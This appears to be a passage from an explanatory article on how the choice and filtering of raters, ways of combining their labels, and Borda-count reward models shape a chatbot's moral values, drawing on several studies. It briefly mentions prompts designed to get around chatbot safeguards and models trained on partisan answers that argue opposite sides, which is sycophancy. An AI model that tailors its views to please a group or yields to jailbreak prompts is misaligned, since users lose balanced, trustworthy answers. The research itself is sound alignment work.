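As in the earlier example, the imperfect check passes 90% of attentive raters and 30% of careless ones. The agreement filter keeps all ten clickers because they match the majority, so their share of the pool rises from 10% to 14%. The consensus filter drops the item if all 100 labels are available, but under the four-out-of-five rule, a 70–30 item survives 56% of the time (calculated earlier), and about 94% of the surviving copies are labeled "wrong".

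### Changing the verdict or only the confidence

If the model has to pick one answer, most of these methods lead it to answer "wrong". The exceptions are the jury, which ties, and the consensus filter, which leaves no label. The other methods differ in how confident the model becomes.

That confidence matters if a developer uses it. Suppose a chatbot is set up to mention moral disagreement whenever it predicts that more than a quarter of people would dissent. It would mention disagreement after training on any of the three soft labels, but not after training on the majority vote or the agreement-filtered labels.

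The careless raters do much less damage here than the majority vote does. Against the 90 sincere labels, the average cross-entropy penalty is 0.637 for a model that predicts 66.7%, 0.639 for one that predicts 70%, and 1.54 for one that predicts 99%.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) suggests that majority labels make models overconfident in the cases where confidence is least justified. Its evidence comes from one dataset and covers only the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts. Each post had only three raters, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a 2–1 split reflected raters' different standards or a misreading of the post.

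Filters can reverse the verdict when opinion is close to even. Suppose 43 raters sincerely call another act wrong, 47 sincerely call it not wrong, and the same 10 click "wrong". The majority verdict is "wrong", by 53 to 47. A perfect validity filter removes the 10 clickers and reverses the verdict, because only 47.8% of the sincere raters said "wrong". An agreement filter instead removes the 47 raters who said "not wrong", although they are the larger sincere group, and leaves a unanimous verdict of "wrong".

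### How comparisons become a chatbot's preferences

Chatbot developers more often collect comparisons between replies than labels such as "wrong". They use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores *r* into a predicted choice:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = e^*r*(*a*) / (e^*r*(*a*) + e^*r*(*b*))

Suppose the first 100 raters compare a reply that calls the act wrong with one that calls it acceptable, and each picks the reply that matches their label. The difference between the two replies' scores that best fits these choices is ln(70/30), or 0.85. Removing the clickers reduces it to ln(60/30), or 0.69. Removing the dissenters means no finite difference fits best, so training keeps increasing the difference until some other constraint stops it.

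The next step, reward training, can remove disagreement that the reward model preserved. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result that this training approximately multiplies the chatbot's original probability of giving a reply by e^(*βr*), where *β* sets how strongly the reward counts. If the chatbot initially gave the two replies equally often, it would call the act wrong 70% of the time with *β* at 1 and 98.6% with *β* at 5. Without the clickers, the figure with *β* at 5 would be 97%. A developer can therefore keep every dissenter's label and still produce a chatbot that almost always gives the majority's verdict.

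### The Borda count

Pooling raters can produce a result that the majority would reject when there are more than two possible replies. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effects of "hidden context", which is anything that affects raters' choices but isn't in the reward model's input. A rater's identity is hidden context whenever developers pool comparisons without recording who made them.

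A reward model trained on raters' comparisons of paired replies provably ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any reply any score.

Suppose 100 sincere raters rank three replies to a moral question:

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
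|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | "It's wrong" | "People disagree" | "It's acceptable" |
| 40 | "People disagree" | "It's acceptable" | "It's wrong" |

"It's wrong" beats both other replies 60 to 40, so it averages 60%. "People disagree" gets 40% against "It's wrong" but 100% against "It's acceptable", so it averages 70% and gets the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the same tendency more favorably, as choosing a compromise that no group strongly objects to over a reply that a narrow majority prefers.

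In this example, an agreement filter can change which response scores highest without removing every minority rater. If it drops 11 of the 40, the average for "It's wrong" rises to 67.4% and the average for "People disagree" falls to 66.3%. The chatbot would then learn to condemn the act instead of describing the disagreement.

The developer can also change the winner by changing which replies raters compare. If "It's acceptable" is left out, only the 60–40 result between the other two replies remains, and "It's wrong" wins.

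Dishonest raters can also change which answer wins. If the 60 majority raters falsely claim to prefer "It's acceptable" to "People disagree", the average for "People disagree" falls to 40% and their favorite wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives raters an incentive to lie like this. Attention checks wouldn't catch these raters.

Pooled comparisons also lose information about how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users are well off and each loses 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information, while each of the other 20% gains 20 units. The average gain is 3.2 units, but only 20% of comparisons favor including the information, so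 the chatbot learns to leave it out.

No method can reliably recover the average benefit from such comparisons alone, because a mild preference and a strong one produce the same click. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the reward model does rank replies by average benefit if differences between raters act like random noise that is equally large for every reply. This condition is plausible for typing slips, but much less so for moral disagreements, which are larger on some topics than on others.

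The link to the Borda count also depends on how developers collect comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result that the training method follows pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. It also cites work showing that developers can make the method follow those majorities by reweighting the comparisons.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply. They tested it on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher on 25% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. One version of their model did so on 13% when they compared replies by the bottom of each range. It was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness, at 66% compared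 with 68% for the ordinary model.

Judging replies to moral questions by their lowest ratings would give a small group of raters something close to a veto. That protects people whom a reply would seriously hurt, but it gives the same power to people with extreme views.

### Whether different raters produce different models

Several studies have tested how much the choice of raters matters in practice. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. Many conversations were about values or controversial subjects. The models' rankings depended on who rated them. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa.

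Kirk and colleagues then drew small groups from the American participants, let each group pick its favorite model, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of ten were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a less popular model. Groups of 100 men tended to pick models that suited the whole sample less well than those picked by mixed-sex groups. Groups of 100 White participants picked models that suited the whole sample well but suited non-White participants less well.

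Participants picked even the most popular model as their top choice among four at most 45% of the time, so no choice of raters would have satisfied everyone. However, the experiment selected among finished models and didn't train new ones on each group's ratings.

Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) trained separate models in *Whose Preferences?*. They showed 1,000 crowdworkers pairs of nearly identical comments, often toxic, that mentioned different groups, such as two religions. They asked whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete only one comment in the pair. They chose 1,500 pairs because earlier raters had disagreed about them.

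People aged 38 or over had 15% lower odds of accepting unequal treatment than younger people, and people whose education ended with high school had 21% lower odds than those with a bachelor's degree. Gender made almost no difference, and differences by race and between Republicans and Democrats were not statistically significant for people's own opinions.

Models trained on a group's labels were not consistently better at predicting that group's labels. Models trained on men's labels scored 62.7% on women's labels, slightly above the 62.0% for models trained on women's labels. Models trained on White raters' labels scored 58.4% on non-White raters' labels, compared with 55.6% for models trained on non-White raters' labels. Training on different groups' labels changed accuracy on a shared test set, but in no clear direction.

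One reason may be that these models learned from raters' guesses about what the average American would say, because Lerner and colleagues had too few of the raters' own opinions to train on. People from different groups may hold different views but have similar ideas about the average American.

Lerner and colleagues also combined the models, giving each group's model an equal vote. The combined model predicted labels from eight of nine broad groups significantly better than one model trained on everyone's labels. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.5% for non-White raters, and also from 63.0% to 68.4% for White raters. Combining models often improves accuracy whatever they were trained on, so equal representation may not explain all of the gain.

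In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot replies on gender-related subjects, then used the ratings to train seven language models. Another language model scored the results. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic, on a 100-point scale, than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 4.9 points higher in models trained on liberals' ratings than in those trained on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher with White raters' ratings than with Black raters'.

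These effects were consistent but small. How the researchers combined the ratings made a larger difference to toxicity:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity, in points |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 24.2 |
| Average rating for each reply | 22.9 |
| Majority vote | 15.8 |
| One rater's rating for each reply | 14.6 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but part of the contrast probably comes from the amount of data. Raters disagreed on 85% of the replies, so requiring full consensus left only about 260 of the 1,761 replies for training. Comparing averaging with using one rater is fairer because both give one rating per reply, and averaging did clearly better. But lower toxicity doesn't show that a model represents dissenters, since some of them may have found the original replies acceptable.

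Training can have much larger effects when the groups give opposing answers. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes models trained on the most common survey answers of either Democrats or Republicans. The researchers gave them posts from the Reddit forum used for Scruples. In two published examples, the Democratic and Republican models argued opposite sides of the same quarrel. The researchers chose those examples for clarity, and the training data excluded minority answers within each party.

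### Raters can only choose among the replies they see

A diverse pool of raters can't teach a chatbot much if all the replies they rate express the same values. Meta's Community Alignment project tested this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about replies to 60 everyday requests. People's preferences varied widely between traditional and secular replies, and between replies that stressed security and those that stressed self-expression. Twenty-one language models almost always gave secular, self-expressive replies in English, and these replies matched only 41% of people's preferences.

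The researchers then trained models with a simulated rater, a language model that always chose the reply closer to one target value. This is like keeping only raters who share a single outlook. When the replies came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, the trained models expressed the target value hardly more often than before. When the researchers told one model to write four replies representing diverse values, the trained models beat the original models on the target value about 70–90% of the time.

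Zhang and colleagues used this approach to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so later users can study where raters disagree. The researchers still filtered for quality, with a training phase, attention tests and human audits of raters' written explanations.

Preference data often has little effect on a model's values, partly because the preferred and rejected replies express similar values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models supported, opposed or stayed neutral on subjects such as abortion and immigration during training. Two popular preference datasets usually changed these stances little, and their preferred and rejected replies differed more in style than in values. When the researchers trained models on pairs of replies they had built to take opposite sides, one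 training method raised a model's support for immigration by 53 percentage points.

Filtering raters should most affect the values a model learns when the replies being compared express different values and the removed raters would have chosen differently from those who remain. It will have little effect when the replies are two versions of the same moral advice.

### Tests depend on the same choices

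Developers also have to choose whose labels to test a model against, since a test based on majority votes counts the model's answer as wrong when it matches the minority's.

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, criticize an earlier comparison of people and language models for using strict majority voting to decide which moral concerns a text expressed. They argue that this left out subtle moral content and kept the less ambiguous cases. Other researchers mark a concern as present if even one rater noticed it. Earlier work using this more inclusive rule found that language models missed more concerns than expected.

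Skorski and Landowska applied a version of Dawid and Skene's model to more than 250,000 labels from nearly 700 raters of tweets, news articles and Reddit comments. By their estimates, the average person missed a moral concern 52.7% of the time and saw one that wasn't there 10.1% of the time. The corresponding rates for the three language models they tested were 19.4% and 16.1%.

The scoring rule can change whether a language model's answer counts as right. Suppose 20% of posts express a concern about harm, and one of three average raters marks "harm" in a particular post. Majority voting records no harm, and the inclusive rule records harm. Dawid and Skene's formula, applied with the human error rates, gives harm a probability of about 29%. A model that answers "harm" is therefore wrong under majority voting, right under the inclusive rule and probably wrong under Dawid and Skene's formula.

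The study's finding that language models usually rank among the top quarter of human raters calls for some caution. Skorski and Landowska added each model to the calculation as an extra rater, so its labels helped determine the answers used to score it. The news collection had only about 1.3 human labels per text, which gave the model a lot of influence. Like Dawid and Skene's original method, theirs assumes one true answer per text, so it can count a thoughtful reader who sees no moral concern as having missed one.

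An independent expert reviewed a selection of cases where language models had found far more moral content than human raters had, and agreed with the models in most of them. This is useful evidence that human raters overlook moral content, but the expert's judgment is also an opinion about whose reading should count.

### Other influences on a model's values

A chatbot can have values that didn't come from its raters, because the model learns from an enormous amount of text before developers collect any preferences. Christian and colleagues used identical preference data to train reward models from two families, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The Llama versions gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while the Gemma versions gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

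More data narrowed the difference, but it took about 100,000 comparisons to largely remove it. A third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many comparisons. These tests used one-word answers, so they don't show how much the models would differ in full moral advice. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) similarly found that the choice of reward model most strongly affected how closely its scores matched people's social and political opinions.

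Developers train models on example replies before they train them on comparisons between replies, and Bhatia and colleagues found that the first stage usually did more to set a model's stances. A small Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to stay neutral on immigration after training on conversations with an older chatbot. Training on a different set of examples barely changed how often it stayed neutral but made it 15 points more likely to express support. The creators of both sets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions.

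Written principles can bypass raters' disagreements. In Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, developers state the principles in advance, and a model uses them to judge replies. Ali and colleagues warn that this can impose a narrow set of values. Removing careless or dissenting raters won't change these principles, which the model applies even if many people reject them.

Language models can also supply the preferences. Bhatia and colleagues note that models write many of the replies in widely used preference datasets and that other models often score them. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) compared training on human preferences with training on preferences generated by GPT models. Models trained on human preferences were usually at least as accurate at simulating the values of people in different countries as those trained on GPT preferences.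 Neither source consistently made the models more accurate or their accuracy more equal across countries.
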